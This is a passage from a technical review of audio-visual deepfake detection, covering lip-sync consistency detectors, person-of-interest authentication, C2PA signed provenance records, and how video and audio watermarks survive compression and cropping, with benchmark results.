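HAVIC did best on recent fakes when it aligned sound and picture in segments of 0.4 seconds. C-MIND, a detector from October 2026, compares the two at every time step. Zong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization*, describe how it works. One network turns two seconds of mouth images into a sequence of embeddings, and another does the same for the sound. At each time step $t$, C-MIND combines the two embeddings into one longer list:

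$$c_t=[\,a_t;\;v_t;\;a_t\odot v_t;\;|a_t-v_t|\,]$$

Here $a_t$ is the sound embedding, $v_t$ is the mouth embedding, and $\odot$ multiplies them number by number. If a number is 0.8 in the sound embedding and 0.7 in the mouth embedding, the product is 0.56 and the difference is 0.1. If the mouth embedding's number is −0.6 instead, the product is −0.48 and the difference is 1.4. A classifier trained on labelled clips learns which of these patterns indicate a fake.

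Zong and colleagues built a test set, SyncSpeech, from recordings of real talks. Some fakes have new speech laid over untouched footage. In others, Wav2Lip also redrew the mouth to fit the new speech. The new speech came either from another person or from the same person on another occasion, in which case the voice still suits the face and only the words are wrong. The table gives the share of clips classified correctly by C-MIND, by a simpler version that summarises each track over the whole clip before combining them, and by ten human viewers.

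| Type of clip | Whole-clip version | C-MIND | Viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 93.1% | 99.1% | 91.6% |
| New speech from another person | 5.9% | 95.6% | 86.6% |
| New speech from the same person | 6.6% | 95.9% | 88.4% |
| Wav2Lip, another person's speech | 83.4% | 95.0% | 37.2% |
| Wav2Lip, the same person's speech | 82.2% | 93.4% | 35.0% |

C-MIND's AUC on these clips was 0.9943. The whole-clip version missed nearly all the fakes with untouched footage, so detecting them seems to depend on how well sound and mouth movements match at particular moments. The failure also makes it less likely that C-MIND relied on any trace left in the sound when the researchers sped up or slowed down some of the new speech by up to 20% to fit the footage. The whole-clip version receives the same sound, so it should have found such a trace if it were easy to find.

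Timing mattered more than the products and differences. A version that only placed the two embeddings side by side at each step had an AUC of 98.9%, compared with 98.7% when it also received the products and differences. The remaining gain came from networks that the researchers had first trained to recognise speakers by their voice and lip movement.

Wav2Lip made fakes for both the training and the test, so the AUC of 99.4% is weak evidence of how well C-MIND detects fakes from other programs. Zong and colleagues therefore also ran C-MIND on 627 fakes from Video-Retalking, a lip-sync tool absent from its training data, and it caught 82.8% of them. SyncNet, which makes a coarser comparison, caught 80.2% of the same clips, but in the researchers' set-up it also flagged 74% of real clips, compared with 0.9% for C-MIND. The researchers didn't test compressed or noisy copies, and none of their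 fakes had sound and picture generated together.

### Lips and head movement

People who are talking also move their heads slightly, in ways that go with the rhythm and emphasis of their speech. She, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync*, argue that lip-sync programs break this link because they produce the lips and the head separately. If $m$ is the mouth movement, $h$ the head movement, $s$ the sound and $i$ the person, such programs in effect assume that

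$$\frac{p(m,h\mid s,i)}{p(m\mid s,i)\,p(h\mid s,i)}\approx 1$$

In real speech the ratio is often far from 1, because lip and head movements depend on each other even when the words and the speaker are known. This dependence is missing when a program handles lips and head separately. It resembles the dependence term between sound and picture, except that both parts are now in the picture. Programs separate them because speech almost determines the lip movements, while many different head movements suit the same sentence. Wav2Lip keeps the head movement of the original footage, and some newer programs predict it with a separate network.

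The researchers' detector, LipDA, examines five frames at a time. One network computes an embedding of the lips, and another computes an embedding of head movement from the positions of 468 points on the face. Training moves the two embeddings together for real clips and apart for fakes, and a classifier then labels the clip real or fake. On AVLips, a set of lip-synced videos, LipDA's accuracy was 97.9% with both embeddings, 74.8% without the head-movement embedding and 53.5% without the lip embedding.

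LipDA does not need the soundtrack. Without it, LipDA had an AUC of 98.7% on TalkingHeadBench and 99.6% on AVLips, whose fakes come from two programs that LipDA had trained on. SpeechForensics, which compares lips and sound over a whole clip, had an AUC of 78.9% on TalkingHeadBench. AVH-Align reached 35.0% there after the researchers retrained it on their own fakes. Wei had measured 28.5% and Liu and colleagues 82.3%, so two of the three measurements put AVH-Align below chance on that set.

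LipDA also classified clips from five unfamiliar programs, with accuracy ranging from 78.8% for InfiniteTalk to 95.5% for OmniSync. Accuracy was 88.2% for Wan-S2V, which generates the whole frame instead of redrawing the mouth. But the real clips in this test came from AVLips, while most of the fakes were made by animating still photos with studio recordings, so some of the accuracy could reflect differences between the two sources.

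It is also unclear whether LipDA measures the rhythm of speech. Five frames last a fifth of a second at 25 frames a second, which is shorter than most nods, so LipDA may respond to finer irregularities in how the mouth and the rest of the face move together. It does worse when the head barely moves. Its AUC was 84.2% on SadTalker, a program that often keeps the head almost still, and at least 96.8% on each of the other nine programs in its training data. It also makes errors when speakers look down or cover their mouths.

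All the programs She and colleagues tested fit a face to a given voice or copy movement from another video. A joint generator produces the whole picture, including lips and head, in one process, so the argument about separate steps does not apply to it. The link between lips and head could still be wrong in jointly generated video, but that would need a separate test.

### Using a generator's attention

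A detector can also get a finer comparison from a generator. Programs that animate a face to fit a voice usually link the two through attention, as joint generators do. The attention pattern gives much more detail than a single coherence score, because it shows which parts of the face respond to the speech and when.

*X-AVDT* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector of the same name that extracts this pattern from Hallo, a diffusion program that animates faces. The detector runs Hallo backwards on the suspect clip, turning it into noise step by step, and records the attention between face and sound along the way. It then runs Hallo forwards from that noise to rebuild the clip, and compares the result with the original. Diffusion programs tend to rebuild generated footage more accurately than real footage, so a close match suggests that the clip was generated. A classifier receives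 the attention pattern, the original clip, the noise, the rebuilt clip and the difference between the two clips.

Kim and colleagues trained X-AVDT on fakes from three programs and tested it on fakes from three others. Its overall AUC was 95.3%, compared with 88.2% without the attention pattern and 90.2% with the attention pattern alone. The most informative result is for HunyuanAvatar, which uses a different generation method from Hallo. On its clips, X-AVDT had an AUC of 97.8%, against 75.9% for the best of the other detectors, AVH-Align retrained on the same fakes. On MegActor-Σ, which copies movement from another video, retrained RealForensics did better than X-AVDT, with 97.6% against 90.2%.

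The method takes about a minute to process sixteen frames, so a ten-second clip at 25 frames a second would take roughly a quarter of an hour. It depends on speech and does poorly on silent stretches and scenes with several speakers. None of the test fakes came from a generator that makes its own sound.

### Other languages and genuine voices

Most of the sets described so far consist largely of English speech. For *BabelFake*, Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) recorded 496 paid volunteers at home on their own devices, speaking English, German, Italian, French or Spanish. They made about 380,000 fakes with four voice-cloning programs and 11 video programs that swapped faces, redrew lips or animated a still image. The recordings resemble video calls more than television footage.

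SpeechForensics had the highest overall AUC of the detectors tested, 79.8%, without any training on fakes. Its AUC ranged from 77.5% on Italian to 83.8% on Spanish, with English at 81.0%, and no language was hardest for all detectors. The differences between groups of people were about as large, with SpeechForensics reaching 81.1% for white speakers and 74.7% for everyone else. The five languages tested are all Germanic or Romance, so the results provide little evidence about Mandarin or Arabic.

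Whether the fake used a cloned or a genuine voice mattered more than the language. The table shows SpeechForensics' AUC for five programs and the share of fakes that human viewers thought were real or probably real.

| Program | AUC, cloned voice | AUC, genuine voice | Viewers fooled, cloned voice | Viewers fooled, genuine voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaLive | 97.0% | 87.7% | 7.2% | 26.9% |
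| AvatarForcing | 85.5% | 75.7% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| MuseTalk | 84.9% | 69.9% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| LatentSync | 82.3% | 49.3% | 26.9% | 66.7% |
| KeySync | 67.1% | 43.8% | 38.1% | 63.3% |

With genuine voices, SpeechForensics was at chance on LatentSync and below chance on KeySync. If the genuine voice comes from the same clip, the program only has to redraw the movements the mouth was already making, which leaves little mismatch to detect. Cloned speech also seems to make the generated picture worse, since detectors that examine only the picture scored lower on LatentSync fakes with genuine voices than on those with cloned voices (an average AUC of 60.3% versus 74.7%). The human figures for genuine voices are rough because they come from only 23 to 30 clips per program.

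AVH-Align, trained only on real video, had an AUC of 18.5% overall and below 22% in every language, meaning that it usually rated real clips as more suspicious than fakes. Its AUC was below 10% on two of the face-swap programs, although a swap keeps the original sound and the timing of the original mouth movements. This is evidence against the explanation that the fakes' lips fit the sound better than real lips do. Other differences between the real clips and the fakes probably contribute. For instance, the real clips are longer, averaging 15.0 seconds compared with 11.8, and AVH-Align adds up evidence over all frames, so longer clips tend to get higher suspicion scores.

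### Short edits in genuine footage

A forger may need to alter only a few words to change what someone said. If the forger replaces only the sound, the lips still form the old words. If the forger also redraws the mouth, the new frames and voice have to join smoothly with the genuine ones before and after them. A clip generated from beginning to end has no such joins, but even a joint generator leaves them when a forger uses it to replace a few seconds of a real recording.

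A partial edit therefore leaves two kinds of evidence, one between the tracks and one within each track. Brief edits weaken the comparison between tracks, because a fifth of a second of speech may fit several mouth shapes. LoCC, a detector by Datta, Jia and Lyu (2026), in *LoCC*, looks within the picture instead. A diffusion model trained on real mouths predicts each frame from its neighbours, and the detector measures the error:

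$$\hat{x}_t=D(x_{t-1},x_{t+1}),\qquad r_t=x_t-\hat{x}_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the mouth in frame $t$, $D$ is the diffusion model and $r_t$ is the error, the difference between the actual and predicted frames. The error stays low in real footage, where the mouth moves smoothly, and rises in altered stretches. A network learns from five frames at a time which errors indicate a fake, then trains a smaller network to judge single frames.

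Datta and colleagues tested how well LoCC finds the altered stretches in AV-Deepfake1M. A predicted stretch counted as correct if its overlap with the true one was at least 50% of the total time the two covered. LoCC's average precision was 41.2%, compared with 23.4% for another detector that checks whether sound and picture stay in step. When the required overlap was 95%, LoCC's average precision fell to 0.17%, so it finds the approximate location of an edit far more reliably than its exact start and end. On LAV-DF, an older set of talking-face videos with short edits, LoCC reached 91.0% at the 50% threshold and another detector, UMMAFormer, reached 98.8%.

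Edits are even harder to find in long videos of ordinary scenes. Huang, Au and colleagues (2026), in *AV-FABLE*, made 16,650 altered videos and paired each with an unaltered copy that had gone through the same cutting and export steps. Half of the videos last more than 88 seconds, and the edits typically take up about 9% of a video. The edits change speech, background sounds, actions or objects, in one track or both. In 561 videos the sound and the picture are both altered, but never at the same moment. A classifier given only the files' metadata had an AUC of at most 54.6%, so the export steps left little sign of which videos had been altered.

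Detectors that rely on comparing the tracks did badly. ICS-Sync had an AUC of 59.6% and AuViRe 64.9%, even after Huang and colleagues retrained both on AV-FABLE. The researchers' own detector, NFSR, reached 96.0%. It takes embeddings of the sound and the picture from Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose AI model, and uses separate networks to detect altered stretches in each track. Qwen3-Omni had an AUC of 52.3% when asked directly whether a video was altered, so its embeddings contained evidence of alteration that its answers did not reflect.

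NFSR also adjusts its embeddings according to their average and spread over the whole video, because a texture or background hum that is normal in one recording may be out of place in another. Removing this step made little difference on familiar kinds of edit. On unfamiliar sources and editing programs, it lowered a combined measure of how well NFSR found the altered stretches from 62.5% to 57.7%.

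These results show that mismatches between sound and picture are of limited use for finding partial edits. As Huang and colleagues point out, both can stay plausible after an edit, and a replaced background sound has no lip movements to compare it with. The comparison is not entirely fair to ICS-Sync and AuViRe, though, because earlier research on this kind of localisation dealt mainly with talking faces. NFSR also has difficulty with generators it had not trained on, with an AUC of 79.4% on their edits. Some of the edits in AV-FABLE came from programs that generate sound and picture jointly, but the main scores combine them with the rest.

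### Checking a video against genuine recordings

Person-of-interest detection tests whether a clip is consistent with the person it appears to show, whereas the checks so far test whether it is consistent with itself. People differ in how they move their mouths, raise their eyebrows and tilt their heads as they talk, and a fake may reproduce someone's face but not these habits. A tester needs genuine recordings of that person for comparison.

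An early method trained a new model for each person and needed about an hour of footage to work well. Two later methods, ID-Reveal and POI-Forensics, train one model on many people. The model learns to give clips of the same person similar embeddings, and the tester measures how far the suspect clip's embedding is from those of genuine clips of that person. ID-Reveal uses only the movement of the face, while POI-Forensics also uses the voice. Both need training recordings labelled with the speaker's identity, and the most common collection, VoxCeleb2, has only about 6,000 people.

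*ExposeAnyone* (Shiohara, Yamasaki and Golyanik, January 2026) uses both a general model and a short adaptation to one person. It first trains a diffusion model to produce facial expressions from speech, using 445 hours of genuine video without identity labels. Fifty numbers describe the expression in each frame and three describe the jaw. Training adds random noise to an eight-second sequence of these numbers, and the model learns to predict that noise from the noisy sequence and the sound.

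The researchers adapt the model to one person by freezing it and training a small added part, the adapter, on genuine clips of that person. The adapter has about half a million parameters, and training it on eight clips takes less than 15 minutes on a single processor. The adapted model should then predict that person's expressions better than the general model does, but should predict the expressions in an imitation little or no better.

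The authentication score is the ratio of the two prediction errors:

$$\mathcal{A}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{person}}(z_t,t,w)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{general}}(z_t,t,w)\rVert^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise added to the expressions, $z_t$ is the noisy sequence at noise level $t$, and $w$ is the sound. The functions $\epsilon_{\text{person}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{general}}$ are the predictions with and without the adapter, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many noise levels and noise samples. A low ratio suggests that the video shows the real person, and a high one suggests a fake.

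Dividing by the general model's error matters because some speech is harder to predict. In an invented example, a calm genuine clip has an error of 0.18 with the adapter and 0.20 without it, a ratio of 0.90. A genuine clip with a lot of laughter has errors of 0.36 and 0.40, also a ratio of 0.90. A calm fake has errors of 0.21 and 0.20, a ratio of 1.05. Judged by the adapter's error alone, the laughing clip would look more suspicious than the fake. Shiohara and colleagues found that neither error could separate real from fake by itself.

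They also leave out the highest and lowest noise levels. The task is easy for both models with very little noise and almost impossible with a lot, so these levels reveal little about the person. The software that measures faces also gave each frame a slightly different face shape, which mixed up shape with expression. Correcting this by using one shape for the whole clip raised the AUC on DFDCP, a set of face swaps, from 46.8% to 93.5%.

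On four older sets of fakes, ExposeAnyone had an average AUC of 95.2%, compared with 77.9% for SpeechForensics, 77.1% for POI-Forensics and 70.2% for ID-Reveal. Its average fell only to 93.7% without the soundtrack at test time, so it relies on sound much less than its design suggests. It detects fakes mostly from how the face moves rather than how well the face matches the voice, and closer synchronisation between sound and picture should therefore not be enough to defeat it.

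### The test on Sora 2

Sora 2 had a feature called Cameo that let users generate videos of people who had made their likeness available. Shiohara and colleagues used it to make fakes of the video creator iJustine, the investor Mark Cuban and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. For each person they collected eight genuine videos from the web. Four supplied 40 eight-second reference clips, and the other four supplied 12 real test clips. They then had Sora 2 generate 12 fakes per person from descriptions and transcripts of the real test clips, to keep the content similar. The whole test has 36 real and 36 fake clips.

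| Detector | What it examines | iJustine | Cuban | Altman | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExposeAnyone | Expressions and voice, with reference clips | 98.6% | 84.7% | 100% | 94.4% |
| ID-Reveal | Face movement, with reference clips | 83.3% | 87.5% | 75.7% | 81.0% |
| Effort | Picture only | 85.4% | 56.9% | 61.0% | 67.8% |
| SpeechForensics | Fit between lips and sound | 54.9% | 64.6% | 63.9% | 61.1% |
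| POI-Forensics | Face and voice, with reference clips | 41.7% | 43.8% | 72.2% | 52.6% |
| AVAD | Fit between lips and sound | 9.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

ExposeAnyone had by far the best average, without training on any fakes. But each person's AUC is calculated from only 12 fakes and 12 real clips, and the real clips come from only four videos. Even if the clips were independent, the 84.7% for Cuban would have a margin of error of about 16 points either way, wide enough to include ID-Reveal's result for him. The detectors at the top and bottom of the table are probably ranked correctly, but the exact figures could change a good deal with more people.

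POI-Forensics did much worse than ID-Reveal with the same kind of reference material, so genuine recordings are not enough by themselves. It may have done worse because it also relies on the voice, which Sora 2 may imitate more accurately than a person's facial movements, but the published scores do not show whether this is the reason.

AVAD ranked almost every fake as more genuine than the real clips. On Sora 2 clips in HiFi-AVDF, however, the same detector had an AUC of 61.9%. Both tests used Sora 2, so the difference probably lies partly in the real clips, which in the first test show only three people in a handful of recordings. The first result is a further sign that a coherence score can rate fakes as more genuine than real clips, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often this happens.

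### Limits of reference recordings

The tester has to know whom the video claims to show and have footage of that person talking with their face clearly visible. Such footage is easy to find for politicians and celebrities, but harder to find for a private person, such as a company's finance officer, unless the person or their employer records some in advance. The tester also has to be sure the footage is genuine, because an adapter trained on fakes would learn their mannerisms.

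To set the threshold, Shiohara and colleagues suggest scoring eight more genuine clips of the person and taking the average score plus two standard deviations. If those clips average 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the threshold is 0.96. This rule was 90.9% accurate on KoDF. Accuracy was 89.7% with the threshold one standard deviation lower and 86.4% with it one standard deviation higher. Checking an eight-second clip takes about 46 seconds, which is acceptable for one disputed video but slow for a platform that receives millions.

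Person-of-interest detection cannot help when a joint generator invents the speaker, such as a doctor, a witness or a reporter, because there are no genuine recordings to compare with the clip. The tester could only establish that the speaker matches nobody on file, which is also true of most real people.

A generator could also learn a person's mannerisms. Sora 2 apparently reproduced the three people's faces but not all of their habits. However, a forger with hours of footage could train a program on one person for longer than Cameo allowed. Copying expressions from a genuine recording of the same person would be simpler still, because the movements in the fake would be that person's own. ExposeAnyone's adapted model can already generate one person's expressions from any speech after learning from a few minutes of video, and a forger could use a similar model to animate the face.

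## Watermarks and signed records of origin

The methods described so far judge a video by its content. Watermarks and signed records are evidence of provenance that someone adds when making or editing a file, so their value doesn't depend on how convincing the video looks. A signed record is extra data that accompanies the file, while a watermark is a faint signal inside the pixels or the sound.

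### What a signed record contains

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, publishes an open standard for signed records called Content Credentials. Each record is a set of statements about a file, such as when and where someone made it, with which device or program, and whether AI was involved. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, gives the example of a camera that signs its photographs. The camera writes statements about itself, adds a small copy of the image and a hash of the file, lists these statements in a "claim", signs the claim and stores everything in the image file. A video camera can do the same.

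A hash is a short code that a standard formula computes from data. SHA-256, a formula that C2PA uses, turns "hello" into a code beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Even a small change to a video file likewise produces a very different hash. To check a clip, a program recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the record. An MP4 file contains both sound and picture, so a hash of the whole file covers both. If a forger replaces the voice, the hashes no longer match, even if the new voice fits the lips.

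The signature protects the record, since a forger could otherwise change the video and write in a new hash. The signer uses a private key to create the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A certificate links the public key to a company or product, and C2PA keeps a list of the bodies whose certificates it trusts. A trusted time-stamp shows that the signer signed while the certificate was valid, so people can still check the record after the certificate expires. The signer is usually the maker of the device or program. The core standard doesn't cover the identity of the person who used it, although extensions can add that.

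Live video has no finished file to hash. Version 2.3 of the specification, from December 2025, added support for live streams. In one of its methods, described in the Streaming Video Technology Alliance's *Manifest Box Validation*, each segment of the stream has its own signed record, which contains the identifier of the previous segment's record. A program can then check each segment as it arrives and detect a break in the chain.

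### How edits form a chain

When someone edits a signed clip in a program that supports the standard, the program keeps the old record, adds a new one that lists the edits, and signs a hash of the edited file. The earlier file becomes an "ingredient" of the new one. If the editor adds narration, the narration and the footage are both ingredients, and each can have its own history.

Only the newest record has a hash that matches the current file. The file normally doesn't contain the earlier versions, so nobody can recompute their hashes from the finished video. The editing program checks each ingredient when the editor adds it, and includes the result in the new record. Viewers have to trust that check.

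The recorded history can also have gaps. In an example from C2PA, someone crops an image with a program that ignores Content Credentials, so the old hash no longer matches the file. If someone else then opens the cropped image in a program that supports the standard, the new signer vouches for the image as it now stands, although no record lists the crop.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature and a matching hash show that a particular signer made these statements about this file, and that neither the statements nor the file has changed since. They don't show that the statements are true. A camera would sign footage of an actor reading an invented confession just as it would sign footage of a real confession, and the record would be accurate about the camera, the time and the lack of editing. Only the claim about who is speaking would be false, and that claim may appear only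 in a caption. C2PA deliberately limits the standard in this way and describes it as a complement to fact-checking and deepfake detection.

Each action in the record can include a source type, which can state that AI generated or edited the content. That statement is useful when the program's maker adds it honestly. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for its Gemini app, warns that Content Credentials cannot establish for certain whether a file is AI-generated. An error message from the app is also weak evidence of forgery, because an honest record can fail its check. The app accepts only records made under version 2.2 of the standard or later, and it does not support records stored separately from the file.

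### Copies that lose the record

Most videos change on their way to a viewer because platforms re-encode uploads, which rewrites the whole file even when the result looks the same. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) explains that re-encoding, resizing or taking a screenshot removes the signed record of origin or breaks its link to the file.

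If a file has lost its signed record of origin, C2PA lets a program look up the record in an online store. The program can read an identifier from a watermark, or compute a fingerprint (a summary of the content that stays similar in near copies) and search for the closest match. In September 2026, C2PA listed 44 watermarking methods and 9 fingerprinting methods for this.

A record found through a watermark or fingerprint is much weaker evidence about the copy. Suppose a news organisation publishes a signed clip with an identifier in the picture, and a forger replaces the voice and re-encodes the file. The identifier still leads to the genuine record, although the words are now false. This is why the C2PA standard doesn't allow a watermark or fingerprint to replace the hash. The viewer has to compare the copy with the original, including the sound.

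### How a program adds and reads a watermark

One of the oldest kinds of watermark spreads a faint pattern over many parts of an image. In a simplified version, the pattern gives each pixel a plus or a minus at random. To store a 1, the program adds one unit of brightness to every plus pixel and subtracts one from every minus pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. To store a 0, it does the reverse. A reader who knows the pattern adds up the plus pixels, subtracts the minus pixels and looks at the sign of the total:

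$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ compared with the average, $w_i$ is +1 or −1, and $m$ is the number of pixels that share the bit.

A full-HD frame has 2,073,600 pixels, so a message of 256 bits has 8,100 pixels for each bit. The watermark adds 8,100 to that bit's total for a 1 and subtracts 8,100 for a 0. If brightness varies by about 50 from pixel to pixel, the picture itself shifts the total by a random amount, typically $50\times\sqrt{8100}=4{,}500$. The watermark reader would then get about 3.6% of the bits wrong, or nine out of 256. If compression halved the strength of the pattern, about 18% would be wrong, leaving around 209 correct.

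Recent systems replace the fixed pattern with two neural networks, one that adds a faint signal suited to the image and one that reads it. Developers train the two together and damage the image before the second network reads it, so that the signal survives such damage. Video Seal, an open system, includes video compression in this training and reads a clip by combining the results from all its frames.

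According to Google DeepMind (2024), its SynthID tool marks every frame of a generated video. For generated sound, it puts a separate signal in the recording's frequencies. Both signals are meant to be imperceptible to people, and only a matching detector can find them.

### How developers set the false-alarm rate

An unmarked video also produces a string of bits when a program tries to read it, so the reader has to require more agreement than chance would give. If the expected message has $n$ bits and unmarked content produces random ones, the chance that at least $k$ agree is

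$$P(k,n)=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}2^{-n}$$

An unmarked clip matches about 128 of 256 bits by chance. Kazempourradi and colleagues require 167 matches, which an unmarked clip should reach about six times in ten million checks. The example with halved strength had 209 correct bits and would pass easily. A 16-bit message is too short for this test, because even a perfect match occurs by chance once in 65,536 checks.

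This calculation applies to one expected message. A service that compares a clip with a million stored messages has a million chances of a false match, so an unmarked clip could match one of them up to 62% of the time. Using longer messages or a stricter threshold reduces this risk.

Some detectors check only whether a message is present, and their error rates can be much higher than those of detectors that look for a specific message. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the four versions of TrustMark, an image watermark, reported a valid message in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images. None of those messages matched the expected one. TrustMark corrects errors in the bits it reads, which sometimes turns random bits into a valid message when they are already close to one.

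The calculated false-alarm rates are also hard to confirm by experiment. The test did not mistake any unmarked clip in this benchmark for a marked one, but with only six clips, the true rate could be as high as 46%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,688 independent clips with no false alarms. The much lower calculated rates depend on the assumption that the detector reads random bits from unmarked content.

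The best figure for SynthID is for images. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, cites a DeepMind paper in which one version of the image watermark was detected 99.72% of the time across worst-case alterations, with 0.1% false alarms. The next best method detected 83.37%. If one clip in a thousand were fake, as in the earlier example, about half the alarms from a detector with these rates would be false, even if every fake had a watermark.

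### The watermark in each track

In October 2026, Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public. Kohli (2026) announced it in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* as a way to check for media from Google and its industry partners. According to Rijo, it recognises watermarks in media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company. For video and audio, it shows which segments contain a watermark.

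Sound and picture have separate watermarks, so a result for one doesn't apply to the other. Google gives a sample answer from the Gemini app in which the sound has a watermark between 10 and 20 seconds but the picture has none. Such a mismatch can have innocent or dishonest causes.

| SynthID in the picture | SynthID in the sound | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Found | Both tracks came from a Google generator, together or separately |
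| Found | Not found | A generated scene with a person's own narration, or with a cloned voice from a program that adds no watermark |
| Not found | Found | Genuine footage with generated music or translated speech, or with a generated voice that changes what the speaker said |
| Not found | Not found | Genuine footage, a fake from a generator without SynthID, or a copy too damaged to read |

Watermarks in both the sound and the picture don't show that the two belong together. A forger could combine the picture from one generated clip with the voice from another, and both would still have watermarks. The watermarks would show that AI was involved, which may be all a viewer needs to know, but not what the speaker originally said.

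Programs that look for flaws in the content also struggle to tell which track is false. Huang and colleagues tested a version of their detector in which the parts that examine sound and picture exchange information. On videos where only the speech was false, it wrongly flagged the picture 11.8% to 15.1% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the untouched originals. When the two parts worked separately, the rate was 2.9% for both kinds of video. A watermark reader avoids this error because it doesn't use the sound to judge the picture.

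### Using watermarks to tie sound to picture

SynthID identifies generated material. Publishers can also watermark genuine material, so that a damaged or missing watermark indicates tampering. *LAVA* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts one watermark in the picture and another in the sound before a video is published. A face swap removes the picture's watermark from the altered area but leaves the one in the sound. Replacing the speech with a cloned voice removes the watermark in the sound instead. On undamaged copies, *LAVA* identified the kind of forgery correctly from the pattern of missing watermarks in 99.5% of cases on one dataset and in all cases on another.

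Ordinary processing can remove a watermark too. When Zeng and colleagues compressed the picture heavily, their system's accuracy at naming the kind of forgery fell from 100% to 50%. Compression usually damages the watermark throughout the video, whereas an edit affects only part of it. The system therefore ignores the picture and relies on the sound if the picture's average suspicion score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.1. This prevents many false alarms, but it would also discard the evidence from a face swap that lasts for most of the video.

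The two watermarks fail under different conditions. Heavy image compression lowered the picture watermark's average precision at finding altered frames from 100% to 45.3%, while the sound watermark stayed at 99.9%. Average precision is 100% when every altered frame ranks above every genuine one. Playing the sound at 95% of its speed cut the sound watermark's average precision to 13.1%. The system could restore it to 99.9% because the difference in length between the two tracks shows how much to adjust the sound's speed. With both kinds of damage and a half-second delay, the combined result was only 50.4%. Zeng and colleagues chose the correction for each delay using the right answers, so the results with delays are an upper limit on what a real user could get.

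LAVA checks whether the sound and picture watermarks are present, but not whether they come from the same video. A forger who combined marked sound from one genuine clip with marked pictures from another would probably pass. A developer could prevent this by putting the same clip number in both tracks. AudioSeal, the sound watermark that LAVA uses, can carry 16 bits, so sound from an unrelated clip would have the right number once in 65,536 times. A forger could still rearrange sound within one clip, which the number would not reveal.

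*Cross-Modal Watermarking for Authentic Audio Recovery and Tamper Localization* (2025) describes a way to link sound and picture more closely, by hiding the genuine sound inside the picture. A mathematical transform turns each frame into 48 layers of numbers, each a quarter as tall and a quarter as wide as the frame. The frame's sound becomes one more layer of the same size, and a reversible neural network blends it into the image. Running the network backwards recovers the sound.

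If a soundtrack is hidden in a video's frames, a checker can compare it with the one the viewer hears. If a forger replaces "we will sign" with "we won't sign" in the audible soundtrack, the two soundtracks will differ at that word. This mismatch between sound and picture doesn't depend on whether the lips fit, so a better lip-sync program would not remove it. The method only works on videos marked before the forgery, and hiding a whole soundtrack leaves much less room for error correction than hiding a few hundred bits.

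### What survives ordinary processing

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested video watermarks on six 1080p clips, each 2.5 seconds long. The main test used H.264, the most common form of video compression, at a typical quality setting (CRF 23, where higher numbers mean stronger compression). The second-to-last column shows the average over eight treatments, including stronger compression, shrinking the video to half size and cropping it to 75%. A picture quality score of 100 means no visible difference from the original.

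| Watermark | Bits correct after H.264 | Bits correct, worst clip | Whole message correct, all treatments | Picture quality (VMAF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Seal, normal strength | 98.4% | 94.9% | 58.3% | 95.5 |
| Pixel Seal, double strength | 99.9% | 99.2% | 77.1% | 86.0 |
| Video Seal, normal strength | 98.6% | 92.2% | 50.0% | 94.0 |
| Video Seal, double strength | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 82.1 |
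| ChunkySeal, a longer message | 89.1% | 65.2% | 2.1% | 96.4 |

After H.264 compression, every clip passed the test for an expected message, even with ChunkySeal, which stores 1,024 bits. To find a lost record, a program must either recover an unknown message exactly, which is much harder, or compare it with every message in its store. Doubling the watermark's strength helped but lowered the picture quality. A still stronger version of Video Seal did worse than the double-strength version, probably because compression damages strong signals too and the watermark reader had not been trained on signals that strong.

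Cropping damages watermarks more than compression does. When still images were cropped to the middle half of their height and width, only 50.3% of Video Seal's bits were correct, about what guessing would give. For Pixel Seal, 82.6% were correct, or about 211 of 256 bits, which is still enough to recognise an expected message. For WAM, the picture watermark in LAVA, 96.4% were correct.

A video watermark can also contain a digital signature, which anyone with the public key can check. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* (2026) presents one such watermark. Software could still verify its signature on all three test clips after H.264 compression at CRF 23 and 28, halving the size, or changing from 30 to 24 frames a second. At CRF 32, it worked on one of the three clips. The standard version failed after cropping. A variant worked on all three clips after a crop to 90% and on two after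 a crop to 80%, but it was less resistant to changes in timing.

Screen recording damages a video in several ways at once. *SPDMark* (2025) simulates it by shrinking the video to 70%, enlarging it again, adding noise, darkening the corners and compressing it to 600 kilobits a second. None of Kazempourradi and colleagues' eight treatments combines damage in this way, so their figures probably overstate how well a watermark would survive screen recording. *Pixel Seal* (2025) reports that combining H.264 compression with cropping and a brightness change lowered the share of bits recovered for every method it tested.

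Sound watermarks held up well in Kazempourradi and colleagues' tests. After MP3 compression at 128 kilobits a second, 99.7% of AudioSeal's bits and 100% of WavMark's were correct. But converting the audio to an 8 kHz sampling rate and back, much as a traditional phone line does, reduced the bit accuracy of one version of AudioSeal to chance, because most of its signal lies between 4 and 6 kHz and the conversion removes everything above 4 kHz. The other version puts its signal below about 2 kHz, and 99.9% of its bits were still correct.

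All these tests involve ordinary processing, and researchers have also demonstrated deliberate removal of watermarks and forgery of false matches.

### Why a missing watermark proves nothing

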